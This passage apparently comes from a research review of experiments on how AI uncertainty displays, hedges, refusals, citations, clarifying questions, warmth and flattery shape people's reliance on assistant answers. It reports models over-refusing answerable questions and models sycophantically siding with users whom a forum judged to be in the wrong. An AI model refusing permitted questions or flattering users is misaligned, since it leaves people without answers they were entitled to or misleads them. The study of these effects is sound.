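Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty. They asked 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. A third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty. Everyone could open the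 sources or search the web.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. This is almost purely a change in acceptance bias, and the opposite of what a designer would want from a warning. Perhaps people were reassured that most words had little or no shading. None of the displays improved the accuracy of people's final answers or significantly changed the gap between agreement with right and wrong answers.

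The diagram of arguments led people to check answers less often. People who saw it opened the sources for 32% of answers, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking.

People who saw the diagram also searched more selectively. They searched for about 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, while people who saw no uncertainty display searched for both at rates that did not differ significantly. People without a display also searched about 34% of the time overall, so most of the searches that the diagram discouraged were probably about right answers. This selectivity did not lead to better decisions. The questions were hard enough that even people who searched often failed to find the right answer.

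The scores were also unreliable. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the kind of uncertainty estimates that a product might show today, and did not limit the experiment to answers with good estimates. Some participants noticed that the AI's stated certainty did not always match the quality of its answers. The experiment is therefore a fair test of current displays, but better estimates might produce different results.

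### A week of uncertain forecasts

Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, but in *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 51 drivers for ride and delivery apps in four US cities use a scheduling tool for up to seven days. The tool recommended when to work and forecast the driver's earnings. Some drivers saw one average figure for the week, some saw a figure for each day, and others saw a range from a bad week to a good one. A fourth group saw the range with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you will earn".

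| | Trust before use (out of 5) | Daily trust (out of 5) | Continued reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.34 | 3.16 | 32% |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 60% |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Range with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 59% |

Drivers who saw only the range trusted the tool more at first than those who saw the weekly average, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Adding cautious wording to the range lowered trust, yet drivers who saw that version were more likely to keep relying on the tool than those who saw the weekly average. Chen and colleagues suggest that the wording may have given drivers more realistic expectations, so that they stayed interested despite trusting the tool less.

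The evidence for this is weak. Cautious wording significantly lowered trust only compared with the plain range, and significantly raised reliance only compared with the weekly average. The 9-point difference in reliance between the two range groups could easily be due to chance. Each group had only about 13 drivers, and a third of drivers did not finish the study. Chen and colleagues counted a missed survey as a sign that the driver had stopped relying on the tool, so their measure partly reflects who stayed in the study.

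The study also didn't test whether drivers followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones. A range of earnings describes how unpredictable the work is, which differs from doubt about whether a claim is true. Two drivers who saw ranges doubted that anyone could earn as little as the pessimistic figure, and one lost trust in the tool partly for that reason. Drivers could also compare the forecast with their daily earnings, feedback that chatbot users often lack.

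### The case for routine hedging

Yona and colleagues make the strongest case for hedging whenever a model is uncertain. Models can't perfectly separate what they know from what they don't, so a model that must either assert an answer or decline will sometimes mislead people and sometimes withhold useful information. Hedging lets it offer an uncertain answer as a possibility to investigate. Yona and colleagues compare relying on such a model to trusting a doctor who is sometimes wrong but reliably distinguishes a diagnosis from a hypothesis.

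One objection is that people stop noticing warnings they see all the time, as doctors do with drug alerts. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their disclaimer might lose its effect this way, and suggest showing such warnings only when errors are especially likely. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure how quickly the effect fades. Selective hedges should hold people's attention better than a permanent disclaimer, because they are rarer and because people who check the hedged claims will more often find a real error.

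People may also be less willing to return to an assistant that expresses doubt. In Kim's experiment, those who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. One complained that it was "very non-committal". The impersonal hedges did not have this effect, but they also did less to improve people's answers. A company that introduces honest hedges could therefore lose users to a competitor whose assistant sounds surer but is no more accurate.

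Why people think an AI hedges may matter too. Just over half of those who saw hedges in Kim's experiment thought the AI had been unable to answer the question properly, which is a good reason to check its answer. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to appear more human. Someone who takes hedges as legal caution has little reason to treat a hedged answer differently from any other.

People may also stop checking answers that come without a hedge, much as drivers with an uncertainty display looked away from the road more. The harm depends on how selective the hedges are and how much the person checked before. With the selective hedges in the opening example, someone who used to check 20 of the 100 answers at random would have found about 4 of the 20 errors, and now finds 12 by checking the 20 hedged answers instead. But someone who used to check every answer and now checks only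 the hedged ones loses the chance to catch the other 8 errors. The absence of a hedge is not a good enough reason to skip checking an answer about combining medicines, where one missed error could be serious.

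## Refusals and withheld advice

A refusal leaves the user with no answer to follow or reject, whereas a hedge gives an answer along with a reason to doubt it. Whether refusals bring users' trust closer to the assistant's accuracy depends partly on why the assistant refuses.

In an abstention, the assistant declines because its answer would be unreliable or of little use, for instance when a user asks about a drug it has almost no information on. In a safety refusal, the assistant may know the answer, but its developers have decided that giving it could cause harm. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a workshop paper on refusals in training data, notes that existing classifications often cover only safety refusals. Some assistants are also designed never to give advice, whatever they know, so that users decide for themselves.

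Among refusals, only abstentions, where a model declines because it is unsure of the answer, can help users judge its accuracy. A model that refuses for safety reasons to explain how to pick a lock may be accurate or inaccurate on other questions. Some questions need a correction instead of a refusal. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* gives the example of a request to name Earth's two moons, when Earth has only one.

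### Two ways to improve calibration

Abstaining from answers that are likely to be wrong could improve calibration by leaving users with fewer errors to follow. It could also signal that the assistant answers only when it has good grounds, so that users can trust the remaining answers more.

Suppose an assistant would get 80 of 100 questions right. One version refuses 60% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right, so its refusals are as selective as the hedges in the earlier example. Another version refuses the same number of questions, chosen at random.

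| | Selective refusals | Random refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 20 (12 would have been wrong) | 20 (4 would have been wrong) |
| Questions answered | 80 (8 wrong) | 80 (16 wrong) |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 90% | 80% |

A user who follows every answer would follow 20 wrong ones if the assistant never refused, 16 if it refused at random and 8 if it refused selectively. Over-reliance therefore falls even when refusals are random, and an assistant that refused everything would eliminate it. Under-reliance doesn't rise in response, because users can't reject advice they never received. Unless researchers also count the right answers that the assistant withheld, refusing will always look like an improvement.

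Refusals are a reason to trust the remaining answers more only if the system selectively refuses questions it would probably get wrong. Users should then expect 90% of the remaining answers to be right instead of 80%. If random refusals raise users' expectations in the same way, they make calibration worse.

Models have some basis for refusing selectively. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that whether GPT-4o abstained depended mainly on its confidence in the answer, and much less on how hard the question was.

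### Removing wrong advice

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an AI system withholds the advice it gets wrong. The researchers asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with an AI system that estimated the likelihood of each condition.

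Half of the clinicians saw all the estimates. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong estimate and, for realism, a few correct ones. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so this system withheld wrong estimates far more reliably than a real one would. The table covers only the conditions for which the system withheld its estimate or would have done so.

| | No AI | Estimates shown | Estimates withheld |
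|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the estimates prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed as many extra necessary treatments when the system deferred to them as when it misled them. Greater reluctance to treat cannot alone explain this, because it should also have reduced unnecessary treatments below the 40% seen without AI.

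Before the six cases with AI, the clinicians who would see this message had to confirm that it was not an opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest either that some still took it to mean the condition was absent, or that the conditions the system did mention came to mind more easily. Missed treatments increased mainly among clinicians who had never used decision support. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

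Simulations of such systems usually assume that people who receive no advice decide as they would have alone. This experiment suggests that the assumption is unreliable, at least when the system answers part of a question and withholds the rest. A chatbot could have a similar effect if it discusses two possible causes of a symptom and declines to comment on a third.

### Refusals as a sign of caution

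In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals make the remaining answers seem more dependable. They had 599 US adults rate 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers prepared the replies with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and deliberately made some false. One group saw nine true answers and nine hallucinations. Two groups saw two refusals among the 18 replies, and two saw four. Within each pair, one group saw refusals without a reason, and the other was also told that the AI had found either too little information or conflicting information.

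People were most satisfied with true answers. They were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the true answers by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

Giving a reason for refusing helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance.

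People thought that a system that sometimes refused to answer was no more accurate in the answers it did give, and no more confident in them, than a system that never refused. They were right not to trust those answers more, since half of the answers were false in every group because the researchers had not tied the refusals to questions the system would have got wrong. The experiment shows that people don't automatically infer reliability from refusals. If the system had refused the questions it would have got wrong, people who reacted the same way would have trusted its remaining answers too little.

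Reactions also depended on need for closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 among people with a low need for closure. Removing refusals to please these users would expose them to errors they are less able to spot.

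Interviews with professionals give a more favourable picture. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that answers only from World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, it says "I don't know", briefly explains why and suggests how to rephrase the question. More than 2,200 people used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them.

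At first, the assistant had about 50 reports and abstained on 40% to 70% of questions, which led some people to switch to other tools. With the same standard of evidence but more than 4,000 reports, it abstained on about 10%. Most interviewees took these abstentions as a sign of honesty, but one said they would switch to Google if the assistant repeatedly refused to answer.

These users differed from Nahar's participants in ways that may explain the contrast. They had professional reasons to avoid errors, many already trusted the World Bank, and they could click through to the page behind each claim. But the study didn't test whether their trust was deserved. One interviewee said of the assistant, "It does not fabricate", but abstentions can't establish that, however many there are. Karnatak and colleagues warn that people may stop checking a system that is usually right.

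### Perceived expertise

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether people follow the advice they do receive, which ratings and interviews don't show. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or dividing up an investment. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. People chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

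One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and they saw only the message "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had chosen at random. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups to switch to a good option they had not chosen, and the main measure was how often they switched. The table separates the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest from the rest.

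| | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others: accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts: mental burden (out of 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Others: mental burden (out of 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Withholding some advice made self-rated experts more willing to accept the rest. Other people became less willing, and although that fall could be due to chance, the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. People's reactions depended on how skilled they believed they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted.

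The AI's advice was always right, and random withholding kept its quality the same for both groups. If the AI had withheld its weakest advice, people might have accepted more of the rest simply because it was better. The random design therefore isolates how people react to an assistant that is selective about when it advises. However, it doesn't test withholding based on real uncertainty, because the AI did not follow its announced policy and the advice it withheld was as good as the advice it gave. A real system would withhold advice mostly on hard decisions, where people need help most, and its remaining advice would deserve more trust.

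Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to cognitive burden. Confident people have to keep reconciling the AI's advice with their own judgement, and eventually stop making the effort. The change in acceptance over time fits this account. Among self-rated experts whose initial answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those who had some advice withheld accepted it 61% of the time early on and 67% later. Withholding some advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance.

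Lower burden explains only part of the effect, however. The researchers estimated that it raised acceptance among self-rated experts by about 2 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. They also measured burden after the decisions, so people who had accepted the advice may have remembered the task as easier. The always-advised group had received more advice that contradicted their choices, which might have irritated them, but the researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement became less receptive. Withholding advice also did not raise self-rated experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations. As in Nahar's experiment, there was no evidence that people took silence as a sign of quality.

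An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra acceptance was useful. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, withholding advice multiplied the odds of accepting later advice by about 2.6, just short of statistical significance. Among those whose first answer was good, it multiplied the odds by about 1.6, which could easily be chance. Self-rated experts' final answers also improved relative to other people's.

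But because all the advice was right, this did not test whether people could tell good advice from bad. Accepting more advice could only improve a decision or replace one good option with another. People who had become more willing to accept any advice would have produced the same results, and would have followed more wrong advice if any had been given.

### The wording of safety refusals

Most research on how to phrase a refusal concerns what users like. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared several styles of refusal, both for requests the model was unable to fulfil and for requests its rules prohibited. People found brief refusals without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, and they generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else.

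Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine having a harmless or harmful motive for a request and then rate a chatbot's reply. The motive had almost no effect on the ratings. People rated bare refusals lowest and refusals with a reason or an alternative somewhat higher. The highest-rated kind of refusal was partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information but leaves out anything the user could act on. It reduced dissatisfaction by more than half compared with a bare refusal.

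Partial compliance may be worse for calibration than these ratings suggest. In Zheng's version, the chatbot was deliberately vague and never said it was withholding anything. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets only general remarks about both may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. That would be an omission error, and Jabbour's clinicians made similar mistakes even though the system told them it was withholding its estimate.

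If an assistant responds "I can't help with that" both to dangerous requests and to questions beyond its knowledge, users can't tell which refusals are evidence about its accuracy. Stating the reason for a refusal makes this clear, a benefit that satisfaction ratings don't measure. Neither Wester's nor Zheng's study measured whether people who received a clearer reason later judged other answers better.

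### Assistants that never advise

An assistant that never gives advice cannot cause over-reliance on its advice, but it also can't help anyone who needs an answer. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026), in *Trust by Design*, argue that such limits can produce appropriate reliance. Their chatbot, CASELy, helps students reflect on stressful situations at university by asking questions based on what they have written. It declines to recommend or interpret anything.

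Hassan and colleagues tested it with four students. Three talked to the chatbot, and one completed the other parts of the exercise without it. The three rated their experience at 1.50 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the fourth rated it at 0. With only one person in the comparison group, the difference could simply reflect that student's mood. The study did not measure reliance or accuracy.

The interviews are hard to interpret too. One student said the chatbot tells you that you are thinking correctly whether or not you are. Hassan and colleagues present this as evidence that it does not flatter people, but it could equally describe a chatbot that agrees with everyone. A policy of only asking questions may suit reflection on personal problems, where the user knows the facts better than the assistant, but it would be little use to someone who needs to know whether ibuprofen is safe with an ulcer.

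### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing discourage models from abstaining. Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

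Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing tests are scored. One way is to deduct k points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if:

p > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of three points, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Changing the tests would not remove the incentive to answer rather than refuse if developers also tune models on people's ratings. Nahar and colleagues' averages imply satisfaction of roughly 3.8 out of 5 for true answers, 3.0 for hallucinations and 1.2 to 1.9 for refusals. A model tuned only to maximise these ratings should answer every question, even those it is certain to get wrong. People's ability to notice errors would not prevent this, because they preferred hallucinations to refusals even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than true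 answers.

The pressure against abstaining is probably weaker in practice. Nahar's participants had nothing at stake in the answers, whereas the professionals who used AVA mostly preferred an honest "I don't know". When participants rated the system overall at the end, those who had seen refusals did not rate it significantly lower, so abstention would lower ratings of whole sessions less than ratings of single replies.

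Training can also favour replies that users dislike. Zheng and colleagues found that several reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, gave their highest scores to bare refusals when the user's motive was harmful, although people liked those replies least. To encourage good abstentions in the same way, developers would need to score accuracy separately from satisfaction.

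### Refusing too much

A model trained to avoid errors may refuse questions that it could have answered. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model from 2024, had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the questions that had an answer.

Models can't perfectly identify their own errors, so abstaining inevitably withholds some right answers. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%. If that confidence matched its accuracy, roughly three-quarters of the answers it withheld at that level would have been right. By the formula above, 77% is a sensible threshold for answering if a wrong answer does a little over three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That ratio may be right for a question about combining medicines, but the threshold is far too cautious for a trivia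 question.

As with the earlier hedges, refusals affect more right answers for each wrong one as assistants improve. An equally selective assistant that is right 95% of the time would withhold about three right answers for each wrong one. Its remaining answers would be 97.7% accurate, a gain of less than three points. With a hedge, users could at least see the right answers and check them.

The harm from a refusal also depends on what the user does next. In Bean's experiment, people who relied on their usual sources identified relevant conditions more often than those who used a chatbot, so sending someone elsewhere can be better than answering. But someone with back pain at three in the morning may take the ibuprofen anyway, without learning that a stomach ulcer would make it dangerous. An assistant that can't judge whether ibuprofen is safe for this person can still say so, and warn that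 people with ulcers should not take it without medical advice.

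## Explanations, sources and conversational tone

Assistants usually do more than answer the question. They may explain the answer, link to sources, ask about the user's circumstances first or reply in a friendly tone. People can check the explanations and sources. Friendliness and praise can change how readily people accept an answer, even though they aren't evidence that it is right.

### Explanations and sources

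In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers were a single sentence, while others also included a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

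| Theta's answer came with | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the differences between rows matter more than the individual values.

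Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the improvement in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was small enough to be due to chance. When answers came with explanations, people rated how well Theta justified them at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. People noticed the explanations but apparently couldn't tell whether they were sound.

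Sources did better than explanations. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects is unlikely to be due to chance. When Theta did give an explanation, adding links shifted agreement in the same directions, but by less.

Some explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. One of Theta's answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by accident on only three of the 12 questions, so something else about those questions may explain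 part of the gap. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so it isn't clear whether people would also have rejected right answers for that reason.

### Whether people open the source

Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no source links, and people opened at least one link for only 26% of the answers that had them. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud on a video call and checked sources 64% of the time. Being watched probably explains some of that difference.

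When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 20% for those who had no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, people who opened a link still gave Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some may have opened a page that didn't settle the question, and others may have missed what it said.

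A citation can also be useless or misleading even when people open it. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) cites research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations did not support the answer, and in which citations raised trust even when they were irrelevant.

Suppose an assistant cites a source for each of 100 answers, 80 of which are right. The source fails to support 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones. A reader who opens every source and rejects every unsupported answer rejects 15 wrong answers and 10 right ones. A reader who does this for a random quarter of the sources rejects about four wrong answers and two or three right ones. A reader who opens no sources rejects none of the wrong answers, and may follow more of them because the citations look reassuring.

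As with hedges, bad citations are a useful warning only if they are more common on wrong answers than on right ones. If an assistant gave 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, each with one citation, and a quarter of the citations failed in both groups, a reader who rejected every answer with a bad citation would avoid five errors but also reject 20 right answers.

The source itself may also be wrong. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes a way to test for both problems. The method splits a response into separate statements, checks each one against the cited page, and uses fact-checking databases and media ratings to judge whether the page is credible. A statement can accurately repeat an error from an unreliable page, and a user who opens the link to check it will find the same error there.

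### Prompting people to check

People who rarely open sources might do so when an answer is hedged. Sohn and colleagues tested this by beginning some answers with "I'm not sure" and giving every answer a source that was either relevant or plainly unrelated. People opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

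This was a pilot with six participants. Across all the answers, whether or not participants opened the source, the hedge lowered adoption by 7 points when the source was relevant and by 10 when it was unrelated. The difference between those two effects could easily be chance. Half of the answers were wrong, but the results don't separate them from the right ones. The pilot therefore suggests that a hedge can lead people to check the source, but not that it helps them reject the wrong answers.

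In a larger experiment, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026) recorded which web pages 199 people opened while answering six hard multiple-choice questions with a chatbot. The chatbot was right half the time, and a search button sat below each answer. On every question, 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page, while 63 people never opened any. Whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. Checking was mostly a personal habit, and people who trusted chatbots more checked less.

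Opening ordinary web pages did not predict more accurate answers either. The researchers had picked questions on which search results conflict or mislead, so this is a hard test of whether checking helps. Consulting another AI tool did predict accuracy, but the link is clear only for questions the first chatbot had answered correctly. A second AI may have reassured people who would otherwise have rejected a right answer, but done little to help people spot wrong ones.

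Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably less accurate when it was right. This is a correlation, and the researchers measured knowledge by asking people how familiar they were with AI terms.

### Clarifying questions

An assistant can ask for missing information before giving advice. This could have helped the participants in Bean's experiment, who often left out symptoms the model needed. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such questions also affect how carefully people read the answer.

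In the November 2026 study, 180 people each worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or renting a flat. The assistant either answered immediately or first asked two questions about the person's preferences. One of its three responses met all the stated requirements, and each of the other two broke one. For example, someone needed a smart lock fitted within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock for self-installation that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on screen, so people could find the mistake by checking the recommendation against them.

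| | Accepted right responses unchanged | Accepted wrong responses unchanged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 0.56 |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 0.66 |

The questions made people accept more responses, both right and wrong, and barely changed how well they told the two apart. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the response, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They also felt that the assistant understood them better and that they had less need to double-check it. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

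Part of the extra acceptance was justified, because the responses matched people's stated preferences and fewer people asked for changes on grounds of taste. But people also seem to have treated any topic the assistant had asked about as settled. When the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, 60% accepted the response unchanged, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They also identified the mistake less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

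Clarifying questions can still be worth asking if they make the advice more accurate. People accepted wrong responses about a third more often after questions, so the assistant would have to make at least a quarter fewer mistakes to keep people from following more wrong advice than they would without the questions. That seems achievable when the right advice depends on a detail such as whether the user has a stomach ulcer. Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of mistakes in advance, so their experiment could not measure this benefit.

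Their pilot study gives another reason not to count on sources to help people catch errors. Each of 21 participants saw one response with a factual error that contradicted its supporting source, and only one participant identified the error. Six spotted a broken requirement, which they could find without opening a source. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment because participants so rarely caught them.

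### Advice for reasons the user does not share

On personal questions with no correct answer, an explanation can still help people judge whether advice suits them. Two advisors might both tell someone to turn down a promotion, one because saying no would leave more time for the children and the other because it would keep the person free for a better offer. If the person doesn't want a better offer, the second explanation gives them no reason to follow the advice, though turning down the promotion may still suit them.

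*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated the decision an AI advisor recommends from the reasons it gives, in a November 2026 study of 121 people. The researchers measured each person's values with a questionnaire and used the results to set up three AI advisors that discussed eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor recommended the decision that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same decision for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's own values for the opposite decision.

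When people chose which advisor they would ask, they picked the one that opposed their favoured decision 40% of the time. They picked the one that matched both their values and their favoured decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. This suggests that people don't simply want an advisor to agree with them. However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked people what they would do, so some may have chosen the "opposing" advisor because they agreed with it.

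The preference faded when people chose advisors for new tasks without seeing what the advisors would say. The share of choices in which people declined every advisor ranged from 12% when the advisor would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them. These choices show which advisors people preferred, but not whether they would follow the advice. To test reliance, researchers could include in the advice a reason that doesn't apply to the person, such as a tax benefit they can't claim, and see whether they notice that the recommendation no longer holds.

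### Conversational chatbots and verification buttons

A chatbot's manner can raise trust even when its claims are absurd. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in reply. According to McVerry, one claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

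The preregistered experiment randomly assigned people to a more or less conversational assistant. It also randomly varied what came with the answer: nothing, a small warning icon, a button people had to press to continue, or an optional button. Both buttons let people see whether evidence backed the answer. Each of the eight groups had about 60 people.

People found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotion. That assumption has little to do with whether ginger cures cancer, so the extra credibility was undeserved. The published abstract and the university's summary don't give the size of the effect. A friendlier manner may also change people's opinions more than their decisions, as in Zhou's trivia game.

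Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to press the button did so, or about 60 people if the groups were equal in size. Trust fell only among people who used a button, and the warning icon alone did not lower it. Those who chose to press may already have been suspicious, so the compulsory button gives a fairer test.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether the buttons helped people reject false claims selectively or only made them more suspicious in general. People may also use the buttons less in practice, since the participants had only one answer to check and believed they were testing a product.

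### Flattery and agreement

Assistants can also win trust by telling people that they are right. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models for it on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models said that the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

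The researchers then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma of this kind and read an AI reply that either supported them or sided with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of conversation.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI (seven-point scales) | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
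|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the AI's responses | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. If the forum's verdicts count as the right answers, people in the first experiment rated wrong advice higher than right advice, which is worse than trust unrelated to accuracy. The effects held whether the AI wrote in a human-like or machine-like style, so whether the AI agrees with users seems to matter more than how it writes.

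The second experiment can't show which AI's advice was right, because nobody judged the participants' real conflicts. Neither experiment had a group that received no advice, so some of the gap may come from the other AI persuading people that they were at fault. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. Still, the results fit Jones's experiments, in which people were more likely to end up agreeing with an AI that had opened with flattery.

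Agreeing with users may be a problem in factual advice too. In the 2026 study of cancer questions, questions that contained mistaken beliefs received more unsafe responses, and people may trust such responses more because the responses match what they already believe.

Park's participants often preferred an advisor that argued against the favoured decision, which seems to contradict this. But they were comparing three replies side by side about someone else's dilemma. People who have just described their own quarrel and get a single reply may care much more about being told that they behaved well.

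### A warmer tone with the same content

Yazan's experiment also tested warmth by giving half the participants a friendly chatbot and the other half a neutral one. Both gave the same answers, but the friendly chatbot's were rewritten with emotional language and emojis, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further.

People with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.030) and about 1.9 times the odds of agreeing with a right one, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth causes over-reliance. But the two increases are almost the same size, so the experiment provides no evidence that warmth affects wrong answers in particular. Warmth seems to have changed people's acceptance bias, making them more likely to agree whether the answer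 was right or wrong. It made no detectable difference to how often they checked.

People rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the friendly one, so the experiment compared a fairly warm assistant with an effusive one.

### Models trained to be warm

Yazan's researchers held the content fixed, but a developer who trains a model to be warmer may change what it says. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model replies in real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on the results. They compared each model with its original version on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

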